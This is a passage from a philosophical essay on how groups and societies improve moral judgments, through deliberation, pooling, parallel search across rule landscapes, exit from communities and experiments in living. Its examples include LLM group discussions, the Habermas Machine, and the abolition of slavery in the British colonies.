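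Later studies cast doubt on whether groups generally become more utilitarian. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked young Chinese adults whether they would divert a trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Alone, 45.5 per cent said yes. Of the 31 groups of three, which had to decide unanimously, 11 (35.5 per cent) said yes, but with so few groups the drop may be due to chance. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* reports a clearer decline, from 52.9 per cent utilitarian answers when people answered intuitively to 43.7 per cent when they thought alone and 37.0 per cent when they discussed the question. About half of that fall happened before any discussion. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis also cites an experiment in which groups that discussed how to divide scarce resources became less utilitarian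 and did more for the worst off.

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* accepts that groups can become more utilitarian but questions the usual explanation. Its model separately measures people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms, and their reluctance to act at all. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, and just as much weight to norms. This is modest evidence in favour of discussion. Almost every moral theory gives some weight to how many people live or die, so a group that responds more to such facts without neglecting norms may be tracking something morally relevant.

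Something similar happens when AI models discuss dilemmas. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models, all since overtaken by newer ones, by having two or three copies of the same model talk for six rounds. When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, the odds of a more accepting rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. There was no significant change when the harm was indirect. Some models became less sensitive to norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. The copies had the same training and read the same dilemma, so conversation can evidently change moral judgments even when nobody has private knowledge to share.

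None of these experiments shows whether the groups' judgments were better. A utilitarian would consider the shift that Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found progress, while a Kantian would think the groups had wrongly persuaded themselves that it was acceptable to use a man's body to stop a trolley.

### Deliberative polls and AI mediators

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which gives people better conditions for deliberation than two minutes of talk between strangers. Randomly selected citizens read balanced briefing papers, question experts and talk in small groups with a moderator. Then they answer a private questionnaire.

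In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and three other issues in this way. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together on policy and felt warmer towards each other, compared with a control group that stayed at home.

A smaller experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported in 2007 on 63 people who discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a liberal city, talked only to each other, as did people from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. The obvious explanation for the difference is that Fishkin's groups were mixed. His participants also had briefing papers, experts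 and moderators, which his control group lacked, so we can't tell how much of their change came from the discussion itself. Whoever writes the briefing papers also has a lot of influence over which arguments everyone hears.

AI could make careful discussion cheaper. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, then revised the group's favourite using the members' criticisms. People preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

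The human mediators were other participants, so a professional might have done better. The members of a group also never talked to each other, and the system didn't check whether what they wrote was true. More importantly for moral questions, the system was built to find a statement that the group would endorse. A group of planters and cotton merchants could have endorsed a clear and fair-minded statement of why slavery should continue.

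### A procedure that uses both

Combining discussion and pooling can let each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether doctors may hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient at the family's request, and it recruits 60 patients, relatives, nurses and doctors to consider the question.

Participants should first write down their judgments and reasons privately. This prevents the first speakers from starting a cascade, and a nurse with an unusual experience will have recorded it before she learns that the consultant disagrees. Sunstein recommends anonymous statements before discussion for much the same reason.

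Next, they should split into 12 groups of five, with no contact between groups. In Burdea and Woon's experiment, a group that had talked was worth little more than one voter, so a single discussion among all 60 might waste most of them. Separate groups can make different mistakes, which is why Navajas, Niella and colleagues got good results from pooling only four groups. Each group should include both patients and doctors, given what happened in Colorado.

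In the discussion, people should give reasons as well as verdicts. They could start with the points that only one person wrote down, since groups tend to neglect those. They could also break the question into parts, such as how often patients find out anyway, how they feel when they do, and whether they have a right to know even if it makes them miserable. Someone who can't state a general reason may still be able to describe a particular patient, and the group should give her time to do it.

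After the discussion, everyone should judge again in private. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found that a group's verdict can differ from what its members believe. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, revised private answers were more accurate overall than the groups' joint answers.

Finally, the hospital should pool the private answers and compare them with the first ones. If six groups moved towards telling patients and six moved away from it, the changes probably depended on who happened to be in each room. If 11 of the 12 moved the same way, they may have found a good argument or may share a bias. Most of the evidence for this procedure comes from factual questions, and pooling would make a shared bias worse. On Burdea and Woon's hard statements, groups were right only 44 per cent of the time even after discussion, and a majority of 101 such groups would be wrong almost nine times out of ten.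 Because patients are the ones who might never learn that they are dying, the hospital should look at their answers separately before trusting the total.

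## Searching for better moral arrangements in parallel

The hospital's 12 groups would all judge a single rule. Many moral questions involve several rules, because how well one rule works depends on the others. A society can look for a better combination by planning it in advance or by changing one rule at a time, as Hayek advised. Or many communities can try different combinations and learn from each other.

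Some philosophers and social scientists picture the search for better moral arrangements as a search across a landscape. Each location is a combination of rules, and its height represents how good or just that combination is. Two locations are neighbours if they differ by one rule.

### Stuck on a low peak

Suppose a farming country allows debt bondage, so people who can't repay a loan have to work for the lender. Reformers propose abolishing bondage, opening a public bank for small farmers, and giving farmers legal title to their land. The country can adopt any, all, or none of these changes, which gives eight combinations.

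With no changes, the country scores 5. Any one change alone lowers the score to 4. If the government only abolishes bondage, lenders stop lending and farmers can't buy seed. If it only opens the bank, lenders take the money from the people bound to them. If it only grants titles, lenders seize the land. Any two changes together score 6, and all three score 9.

A government that makes one change at a time, and keeps it only if the score rises, will try each of the three changes, see the score fall to 4, and reverse it, so the country stays at 5. But a country that starts with two of the changes, perhaps because of a historical accident, can add the third and reach 9 by the same method.

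This can happen only because the rules interact. If changing a given rule always added or subtracted the same amount, the landscape would be smooth and single improvements would always lead to the top. The biologist Stuart Kauffman formalized this in his NK model, which he applied to genes. *N* is the number of elements, here rules, and *K* is the number of other elements that affect what each one contributes. When *K* is zero, the landscape is smooth. When *K* is *N* − 1, every rule affects every other, and the height of a location is unrelated to the height of its neighbours.

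In that extreme case, the probability that a location is a peak, meaning it is higher than all *N* of its neighbours, is 1/(*N* + 1). Ten yes-or-no rules give 1,024 combinations and, on average, about 93 peaks. A society that changes one rule at a time, and only when the change is an improvement, will stop at the first peak it reaches.

A deliberating group could consider changing several rules at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 rules, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and the group would have to predict how each would work. So the landscape model counts against Hayek's advice to reform one rule at a time, but it also supports his doubts about planners.

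Parallel search can help with both problems. Suppose several farming countries each start with a random combination of the three changes, then make improvements one at a time, chosen at random. A quarter of the time, a country ends up at 5, either because it starts there or because it starts with one change and reverses it. Otherwise it reaches 9. With three countries, at least one reaches 9 about 98 per cent of the time, and the others can copy it if they recognise that it is better.

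### Gaus's argument against following an ideal

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus used the landscape model to criticise theories that describe a perfectly just society for people to aim at. He argued that institutions interact, and that we know much less about arrangements very different from our own than about similar ones.

Replying to critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that must organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, so there are 81 combinations. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets handle the other three. A socialist scores this society's justice at 50. Her ideal, which she scores at 100, has democratic control of everything except private goods.

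Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society closer to her ideal. But while incomes remain unequal, the rich might dominate the vote, so justice could fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise justice to 60, but it would give experts power and move the society away from self-government. She has to choose between a more just society and one that looks more like her ideal. Gaus calls this "The Choice" and thinks it is almost certain to arise when many institutions interact.

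A temporary loss might be worth accepting if she could rely on the score of 100. But nobody has lived in her ideal society, and social scientists mostly study arrangements like the present one. Gaus expects that she would drastically revise her view of the ideal if she ever got near it. She would then have made her society less just in pursuit of a peak that might not exist.

People with other perspectives can help because they see a different landscape. Someone who regards bureaucratic control of incomes as a stage on the way to democratic control will think that the rise to 60 leads towards the ideal, and so will see no conflict. Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, therefore treats moral diversity as a resource for discovering better ways of living. He concludes that people who want to know what justice requires "must live with, and learn from, those who get it wrong".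 An open society lets them do this, although it can never unite behind any one ideal.

Gaus admits that the people with the most to teach us may be the hardest to understand. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may each think the other is mad. But the evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. Gaus hopes ideas will travel along such chains.

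In a more rugged landscape, a society may also have to jump further to escape a low peak, and it can predict less about where it will land. If the farming country explored only nearby arrangements, it would stay at 5. It escapes if somebody divides up the possibilities differently. A banker may think of the public bank and the land titles as a single reform, because a bank needs security for its loans. For her, the combination that scores 6 is one step away, and once the country adopts it, anyone can find the step to 9.

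### Diverse searchers against the best ones

The banker illustrates the mechanism that Hong and Page (2004) model in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. If people take turns improving a solution, the group stops only where every member is stuck. Someone with a mediocre record can therefore help the group if they get stuck in different places from everyone else.

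In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle and each has a random height between 0 and 100. A searcher has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, tries them in order, and moves whenever a step leads somewhere higher. Working alone with steps of up to 12, the best searcher in one typical run reached an average height of 87.3, and the worst reached 84.3. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best searchers averaged 92.6, while groups of ten chosen at random averaged 94.5. The best searchers tended to resemble each other and so got stuck in the same places. The gap was smaller for groups of 20, at 93.8 against 94.7.

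Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, there is a group size at which randomly chosen searchers will beat the best searchers from a sufficiently large pool. The theorem assumes that all the searchers share one measure of height, that there is a single highest point, and that nobody ever moves to a lower point. It also assumes that no searcher always finds the top alone, that at every point below the top, someone can move to a different one, and that one type of searcher is better than all the others.

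The proof first shows that a large enough random group almost certainly includes every type of searcher, so its members together find the top. It then shows that a much larger pool contains enough copies of the single best type to fill the group of the best searchers. These copies all get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than one of them.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked both the theorem and the simulation. As stated, the theorem is false, because two searchers could pass a problem back and forth between equally good solutions forever. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes this, but Thompson thinks the corrected theorem is trivial. With six types of searcher, for example, it might compare 50 searchers chosen at random with the best 50 out of 10,000, who would all be identical, unlike real job applicants.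 Thompson reproduced the simulation's result, but found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

Thompson is right that the theorem offers no guidance on whom to hire or who should govern. Her result about diversity is less decisive because it uses Hong and Page's own measure, which compares step lengths position by position. A searcher with steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with steps of 9, 5 and 6, although both check the same distances. The groups that score highest may therefore not be diverse in a useful way.

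Another problem is that the heights are random, so skill at searching one landscape helps little on the next, whereas real expertise carries over between similar problems. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, criticise the use of Hong and Page's result to defend democracy against rule by experts. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not reliable evidence about when, which seems the fairest verdict. The simpler point about the banker still holds, because it doesn't depend on clones or on the claim that she is better than an expert.

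### Why it can help to copy slowly

Communities that search in parallel also have to decide when to copy each other. Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007), modelled searchers who imitate more successful ones. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied an early leader and stopped exploring alternatives.

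Suppose there are four farming countries. One has made no changes and scores 5, while each of the others has made a different single change and scores 4. Copying a neighbour takes a year, and working out a new reform takes ten. If the three reforming countries hear about the country scoring 5 immediately, they reverse their reforms and all four then stay at 5. If they hear nothing, they spend ten years at 4, but each then adds the change that helps most and reaches 6. After 20 years they are at 9, and the fourth country can copy them.

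This doesn't mean communities should cut themselves off. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) reports that most studies favour moderate contact over both isolation and full connection. Even full connection need not be harmful. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes earlier findings that people copy imprecisely, which can preserve enough variety for fast communication to still help. In simulations, Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, found that groups whose members copy a randomly chosen better solution can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one.

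Performance also depends on whether people copy each other or work something out together. In the model from *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), poorly connected networks do better when people mostly copy, and highly connected ones do better when people mostly collaborate. Highly connected groups can get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that networks that gradually become denser can outperform any fixed network, because people explore independently before they pool what they have found.

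These results bear on how to organise a long reflection. If it were a single worldwide conversation, people might settle too early on whichever view was most persuasive at the start. Keeping several groups apart for some years, then letting them compare conclusions, would reduce this risk without giving up deliberation.

### Which way is up?

In these models, searchers can tell how high a point is once they find it, and Hong and Page's searchers also agree about it. People searching for better moral arrangements may be unable to tell how good one is, and may disagree about it. A moneylender may think that the farming country was at its best before the reforms, and moneylenders governing a neighbouring country would see nothing to copy. People could vote on which of two arrangements is better, but that helps only if they are competent to judge.

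Communities may also mistake something else for height, which is the problem of fitness and goodness again. Suppose bonded labour makes grain cheap, so the unreformed country exports more and looks richer. Other countries will copy it if they judge by wealth, and a country that had reached a height of 9 might undo its reforms. More communities and faster copying would then bring them all to the wrong peak sooner.

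Michelini and Osorio, in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025), modelled scientists who judge research approaches by different standards. The 30 simulated scientists assemble approaches from ten components, and the value of each component depends on five others. When the scientists share the same standards, they do better in the long run if each talks to only two neighbours, as Lazer and Friedman would expect. When their standards differ, they do better if everyone talks to everyone and also reports the approaches they tried and rejected, because an approach that one scientist rejects may suit another.

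Under those conditions, groups with different standards can do better than groups with the same standards. In the main version of the model, this happens once the scientists disagree about roughly three in ten of the elements they evaluate, though it also depends on how many views there are about each element.

If the model is right, Gaus's chain from the evangelical to the atheist has a weakness. In a sparse network, an idea gets lost if the person in the middle has no use for it, even if the next person would have valued it highly. To prevent this, the Catholic scientist would have to pass on ideas he rejects and explain them well enough for others to see their appeal. That takes some deliberation, since people who merely copy what they like will not pass on the rest.

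Michelini and Osorio assume that every scientist's standards are legitimate, and they measure success by how satisfied the scientists are by those standards. This is reasonable for climate scientists who want different things from a model, but it works badly for slavery. A planter who learned about crop rotation from an abolitionist and used it to get more work out of enslaved people would count as a success. Each scientist can also adopt a different approach, while people who live together usually need the same rules about property and violence.

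Gaus likewise leaves the content of each perspective out of his model so that it can apply to any theory of justice. He can therefore explain how people who are stuck might find arrangements that are better by their own standards, but not whether those standards are right. A moral realist needs a further reason to think that diverse communities will correct the standards themselves. A constructivist has less to explain, but still has to exclude standards that suitable agents would reject.

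Real communities also suffer at the low points, unlike simulated searchers. In the example, three countries spend a decade at 4, during which some farmers can't buy seed and others lose their land. Whether it is fair to ask this of them is a moral question, separate from the difficulty of learning from an actual social trial.

### Communities that people can leave

People who disagree about what makes a community good can still choose where to live. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single community would be best for everyone, because people differ too much. He proposed a framework in which people would be free to found communities, join any that would accept them, and leave. Each community could be as strict or as communist as its members liked.

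Nozick saw this partly as a method of search. People would try many societies instead of designing the best one, and they would abandon or alter those they found wanting. Exit provides some of the correction that traditions often lack. It lets people act on what they know from experience about a community, even if they can't put it into words, just as an apprentice can leave a master who beats him.

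How much we can learn from people staying depends on how much they would lose by leaving. Suppose a woman's life in her village scores 40 and life in the next town would score 60, but leaving would mean losing her family and her share of the farm, a loss equivalent to 30. She stays, so the village could treat her considerably worse than the town would and still keep her. Young children can't leave at all, and Nozick accepted that they pose a difficult problem, since somebody has to make sure they learn about the alternatives.

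Exit can also remove the people who might have corrected a community. Suppose 40 of a village's 100 adults want to end a harmful custom. If they all leave, everyone who remains supports the custom, although nobody has changed their mind. The children who remain may never hear an objection to it. Gaus similarly criticizes dividing society into like-minded communities because their members lose contact with the people who could teach them something about justice.

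Freedom to leave protects outsiders even less. A community that raids or conquers its neighbours may attract newcomers with the wealth it takes. Nozick therefore gave a central authority the job of stopping communities from invading each other. That authority needs rules about what counts as coercion and who is free to go. Competition between communities is a poor way to find those rules, because the communities that break them may win.

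Gaus prefers overlapping networks to separate communities, partly because the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom found that dividing people into separate jurisdictions tends to cause conflict. In his example, a vegetarian called Alf who eats foie gras has to answer to the other vegetarians in his circle, but not to Gaus, who eats meat. Alf can also leave the circle without leaving his town, his job or his church. This makes leaving much easier and keeps him in touch with people who disagree with him, but it doesn't protect the geese used to make foie gras.

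Networks like these can try out new rules that their members can follow without everyone else doing the same. Students in the 1960s adopted new rules about sex, which spread widely, although many rural areas and much of the American South kept the old ones. The same generation could not informally change the rules of property, because people who trade and live side by side need to share them. Gaus thinks democratic legislation is indispensable for reforming rules this basic.

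He adds that people can sometimes shift a shared rule by reinterpreting it. When Gaus was a boy, parents could hit their children as long as they weren't too violent, and a mother smacking her child in a supermarket attracted little notice. Some people then began applying a stricter idea of what was too violent, and others gradually accepted it. The children could not have changed the rule by leaving, so they depended on adults changing their minds.

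## Testing moral ideas through experiments in living

In most models of moral search, people can see how good an arrangement is as soon as they reach it. Real communities have to find out, for example by living under it for a while.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should be free to try "different experiments of living", as long as they did not injure others, so that they could discover in practice what each way of life was worth. He applied the same idea to socialism. Liberty Fund (2015) lists his three conditions for socialist experiments: people must join voluntarily, the trial must be on a moderate scale, and a successful one must spread by example. If a commune of 200 willing adults fails, most of the harm falls on people who accepted the risk, and everyone else can learn from the failure.

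Experiments in living can also vindicate a custom. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), thinks they help us discover why some existing arrangements succeed. For example, a commune that abolishes private bedrooms may learn within a month why people need privacy.

### Mill as his own subject

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, argues that Mill tested a whole theory of the good on himself. This was Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that pleasures differ only in amount. Mill's father brought him up on it and trained him to find his happiness in improving the world. In autumn 1826, when he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at that instant. He realised he would not, and fell into a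 depression.

On this reading, a moral experiment has three steps. First, a conception of the good predicts how life under it will go. Bentham's theory, for example, implied that someone with Mill's education and purpose should find life worth living. Second, someone lives by that conception. Third, that person judges the result and, if it is bad, looks for a conception that explains both what went wrong and what put it right.

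Mill recovered partly by reading poetry, and concluded that his education had neglected feeling and imagination. According to Anderson, he learned that some goods, such as beauty, dignity and nobility, rank above others, and that we enjoy them because we recognise their excellence. Bentham's theory did not allow for either idea.

A follower of Bentham could answer that Mill applied Bentham's own standard when he judged the experiment a failure because it made him miserable. Perhaps Mill learned only that poetry is a better source of pleasure than political reform. Whether this answer succeeds depends on why poetry helped. If Mill could enjoy poetry only by believing that beauty matters for its own sake, then Bentham's theory was a bad one for him to live by. But the theory might still have been true, since a true theory can be bad for the people who believe it.

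The experiment also had only one subject, Mill, who judged the results himself. His father had started him on Greek when he was three, and an education like that might have depressed him regardless of the theory behind it.

### Value judgments as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people should test all their value judgments like this. In his view, to call something good is to predict that you would value the results of choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* paraphrases this as "try it, you'll like it". For example, a woman who gets a stomach ache whenever she eats ice cream may decide that the lactose-free kind would be better. She tries it, and changes her mind if it tastes awful.

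This seems to test only means, since the woman already knew that she wanted ice cream without the pain. Dewey replied that people often change their ends when they learn what they involve. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log across it is narrow, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side, so she no longer wants to go to the lake. Likewise, a town that sets out to end street begging may find that this would mean jailing hungry people, and realise it had wanted something else.

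But the walker gives up the lake because she values her safety, which she takes for granted. Dewey accepted that every inquiry takes some values for granted, and said people can examine them on another occasion. This causes trouble when the person running the trial has bad values. If a planter tries a harsher overseer and likes the larger harvest, he has tested a value judgment, unless he also has to count what the overseer does to the people in the fields. Dewey did want people to consider the consequences for everyone, but that is a moral principle, and the planter's trial can't establish it because he needs it to know which consequences to look at.

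Dewey also thought that argument alone can make a value judgment plausible but can't confirm it, and that there may be better ways of living that nobody has tried. If he was right, a long reflection in which people only talked would end with untested hypotheses.

### What argument missed about slavery

Elizabeth Anderson later used Dewey's approach to study how people came to reject slavery. As a contractualist, she thinks the principles of right and wrong are those that everybody could accept together. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast episode from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she argues that philosophers can't work out these principles alone, because what other people can accept is partly a matter of fact.

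Powerful people also tend to mistake their own interests for what is right. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes Anderson opening a lecture on abolition with John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade. He became horrified by it only after the abolitionist movement began to challenge it.

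Even opponents of slavery could be biased. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, believed that slavery violated people's rights, yet he proposed to keep most slaves in bondage for decades so that their owners would not be ruined. Because he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, Anderson infers that he cared less about black slaves than about white women. He may instead have thought that slaveholders would block anything faster, which was the reasoning behind gradual emancipation in much of Latin America. But gradual emancipation still put the burden on the slaves, who had to remain in bondage to secure their owners' cooperation.

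American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson's best evidence against them is that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. If slaves had been as contented as their owners said, far fewer would have run away. The escapes therefore tracked the truth about whether slaves accepted slavery, which for a contractualist is close to the question of whether slavery was wrong.

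Anderson uses "contention" to mean rejecting a rule, demanding a change and disrupting business as usual until the powerful have to take notice. Slaves broke tools, walked off plantations and published accounts of their lives, and abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. She compares contention to blinding in a drug trial. Blinding removes a known source of error, so the result deserves more confidence, though it may still be false.

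This comparison helps with a problem she raised in a talk at Ohio State University: how we can know that abolition was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are right. We can check whether people changed their minds after hearing evidence they had previously ignored. Having heard such evidence counts in favour of a change of mind on any subject, so this test doesn't presuppose that slavery is wrong.

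One reply is that contention may work by force. Anderson's examples include northern businesses that pressed southern department stores to desegregate because the bad publicity was hurting trade. The store owners changed their behaviour but perhaps learned nothing. Reactionary movements can be disruptive too. White parents who blockaded a school to keep black children out made it very clear what they would not accept. So protest is good evidence that people object to something, but others still have to work out whether everyone affected could accept the objection.

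The timing of abolition may also have had another cause. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes the start of the British campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s to the political and moral climate after the American Revolution. That climate may explain why people began to examine the trade when they did, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were wrong.

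A more serious objection is that a single historical case can't show that moral argument generally fails. Many countries have laws protecting children and animals, although neither group organised a movement. Sympathy and argument must account for much of that protection. It is more plausible that contention exposes biases that argument tends to miss than that people never improve morally without contention.

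### Local trials with shared measures

Protest can show that a rule is unacceptable without showing what should replace it. Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, propose a system of government for finding out. The US Congress would fund local reforms in areas such as welfare or job training if each locality publicly declared its goals and how it would measure progress. Local councils would choose their own methods, compare their results with those of similar places, and correct what was going wrong. They would also periodically revise their goals and measures. Sabel and Simon, in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, describe the same division of responsibility. Local units have broad discretion, and the central government assesses them in ways that keep them learning.

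Suppose a town judges its buses by punctuality. Passengers point out that the buses run on time but not when shifts start, so the town begins to measure how many people can get to work. Then residents near a new stop complain that it attracts crime, and the town starts measuring crime too. Each change draws on local knowledge that a transport department would probably lack. Each also changes what the town counts as a good bus service, much as the walker in Dewey's example changed her mind about the lake.

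Revising the measures also makes it easy to hide failure. If a city promises to reduce the number of homeless people from 200 to 100 but only reaches 180, it could stop counting the 90 who sleep in cars and claim it met its goal. A city that changes its measure should therefore keep publishing the old figure beside the new one.

Dorf and Sabel rely on the courts to protect individual rights, and think the experiments themselves would help. A prisoner who complains about solitary confinement could point to a prison that keeps order without it. The prison governor could then no longer say there was no alternative.

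### The "mighty experiment"

When the British colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, introduced the bill to abolish slavery in the colonies, he called it a "mighty experiment". King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* describes its most disputed part, under which most former slaves became "apprentices" from 1834 and had to go on working for their old owners, largely without pay. The government hoped this would ease the transition and keep the sugar estates running. Colonies could shorten the apprenticeship but not lengthen it, and Antigua did without it. The arrangement combined a common limit with local variation, as Dorf and Sabel would later recommend, but it gave the apprentices no say in the terms.

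Antigua's immediate emancipation went well. Jamaica, where about half the slaves under British rule had lived, was the hardest test. The government sent about 60 special magistrates to protect apprentices there, but apprentices who refused to work came before local magistrates, most of whom were planters. These local magistrates ordered floggings and sentences on the treadmill. An official inquiry that began in 1836 heard from apprentices, including James Williams, and called the treadmill at one house of correction "an instrument of torture".

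Abolitionists publicised the findings. *Jubilee's Experiment*, a history of emancipation in the British West Indies, emphasises how former slaves forced an end to the system through testimony and resistance. All the apprentices became free on 1 August 1838. The trial had shown fairly clearly that planters would use apprenticeship to preserve much of slavery.

Historians disagree far more about the results of emancipation. Emmer, in *The Big Disappointment*, reports that plantation output fell sharply, as opponents of abolition had predicted. Where land was available, many former slaves left to farm for themselves. Their incomes usually fell, but higher wages did not bring them back to the plantations. Other historians mostly blame the planters for what went wrong, but Emmer thinks the planters had little room to offer better terms and that the former slaves' choices were decisive.

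If former slaves could have earned more on the estates and still preferred their own plots, they evidently thought that independence was worth the lost income. Their choice wasn't entirely free, because planters evicted some people who would neither work for them nor pay rent. But it is still better evidence of what the former slaves valued than sugar exports, by which a planter would have called emancipation a failure.

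Emmer also concludes that their life expectancy declined, but notes in the same essay that no mortality rates exist for people who left the plantations. Planters had kept careful records of the people they owned, and nobody kept similar records once those people were free, so the evidence is weakest for those whose lives emancipation changed most.

None of these results could have shown that slavery was right. Even a 90 per cent fall in sugar output would not have justified enslaving anyone again. The experiment tested predictions about the effects of emancipation, and it helped people work out what freedom required. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the second point as the important one. Many white abolitionists had favoured freedom in the abstract but had a narrow idea of it. Former slaves in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over the terms of their work and won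 more freedom than those abolitionists' principles would have given them.

### How far to trust the results

People get used to bad conditions, so a trial can make a bad rule look acceptable. Suppose a care home locks its residents' bedroom doors at night, and after a few months nobody complains. The home could test whether this is only habit by locking the doors in one wing for three months and then unlocking them, while doing the reverse in another wing. If residents simply prefer whatever they are used to, those in the two wings will disagree at the end. If most people in both wings prefer unlocked doors, habit is a poor explanation. Three months may be too short for someone who has lived under a rule since childhood, and the views of people who left long ago may then be more informative.

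The result also depends on who judges it, as the Caribbean case shows. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting each affected group choose a measure before the trial begins, then publishing all the results. If planters and labourers had both seen their chosen measures improve, it would not have mattered whose measure was better. When the measures conflict, more data may not help, and people have to discuss whether families' independence matters more than sugar shipments.

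Working out what caused a result is difficult too. Antigua did well without apprenticeship, but it was small and densely populated, with little spare land. Emmer notes that plantations on islands like this often prospered after emancipation, probably because former slaves had fewer alternatives. Antigua's success may therefore be due more to scarce land than to immediate freedom. The best remedy is to compare several places with similar amounts of land but different rules. A modern government could also introduce a reform in different towns at different times, in an order drawn by lot. Even then, a rule that works in one town may fail in another where the other rules differ.

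Some experiments do permanent harm. The end of apprenticeship did not undo the suffering of a woman whom a magistrate had sent to the treadmill in 1835. Keeping trials to a moderate scale, as Mill insisted, helps limit such harm, as does agreeing beforehand on what would stop them. Waiting can also do permanent harm, since slaves never got back the years they lost while emancipation was delayed. But some steps cannot be tried on a small scale. Nobody can test self-copying space probes by releasing a few and recalling them if the results are bad, so people have to judge that kind of step by argument and by evidence from elsewhere.

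Mill's other safeguard, voluntary participation, fails for children, because parents who join a commune take their children with them. The best reply is that children never choose the arrangements they grow up under, whether in a commune or an ordinary village. That doesn't make every trial acceptable, but it means the same objection applies to customary arrangements. Trials involving children should carry less risk than those involving only adults, and outsiders should inspect them. Researchers should also ask the children what they think once they have grown up.

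Outsiders need similar protection. If a town moves its drug users on to the next town, the results should include the neighbours' experience. Hens can't describe their experience, but a farmer can let them choose between a cage and an open floor. Their choice is evidence about the cage, as escapes were evidence about slavery, though it is weaker. A vet should also examine their bones, because a hen may prefer something that later injures her. People who are not yet born can't report their experience in time, so somebody has to estimate the effects on them.

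### Who tries and who judges

In experiments in living, many separate groups each decide what to try. A care home can try unlocking its doors because a night nurse thinks it would help, without waiting for a national commission to settle what dignity in old age requires. The nurse may not be able to explain why she expects it to work. Such trials use the dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought planners would miss.

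Evaluation is different because people do it deliberately and in public. Suppose one care home charges £700 a week and 20% of its residents have bedsores, while another charges £800 and only 5% do. If families can see only the prices, the first home may attract more customers, and others may copy it. An inspector who publishes bedsore rates gives families a reason to choose the second. The inspector doesn't have to design either home, but someone must decide that bedsores are worth counting.

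That decision can leave things out. The second home's published figures will look good even if its residents are desperately lonely. The inspectors will find out only if a resident or a visiting daughter can complain about something the inspectors did not ask about, and the inspectors have to respond.
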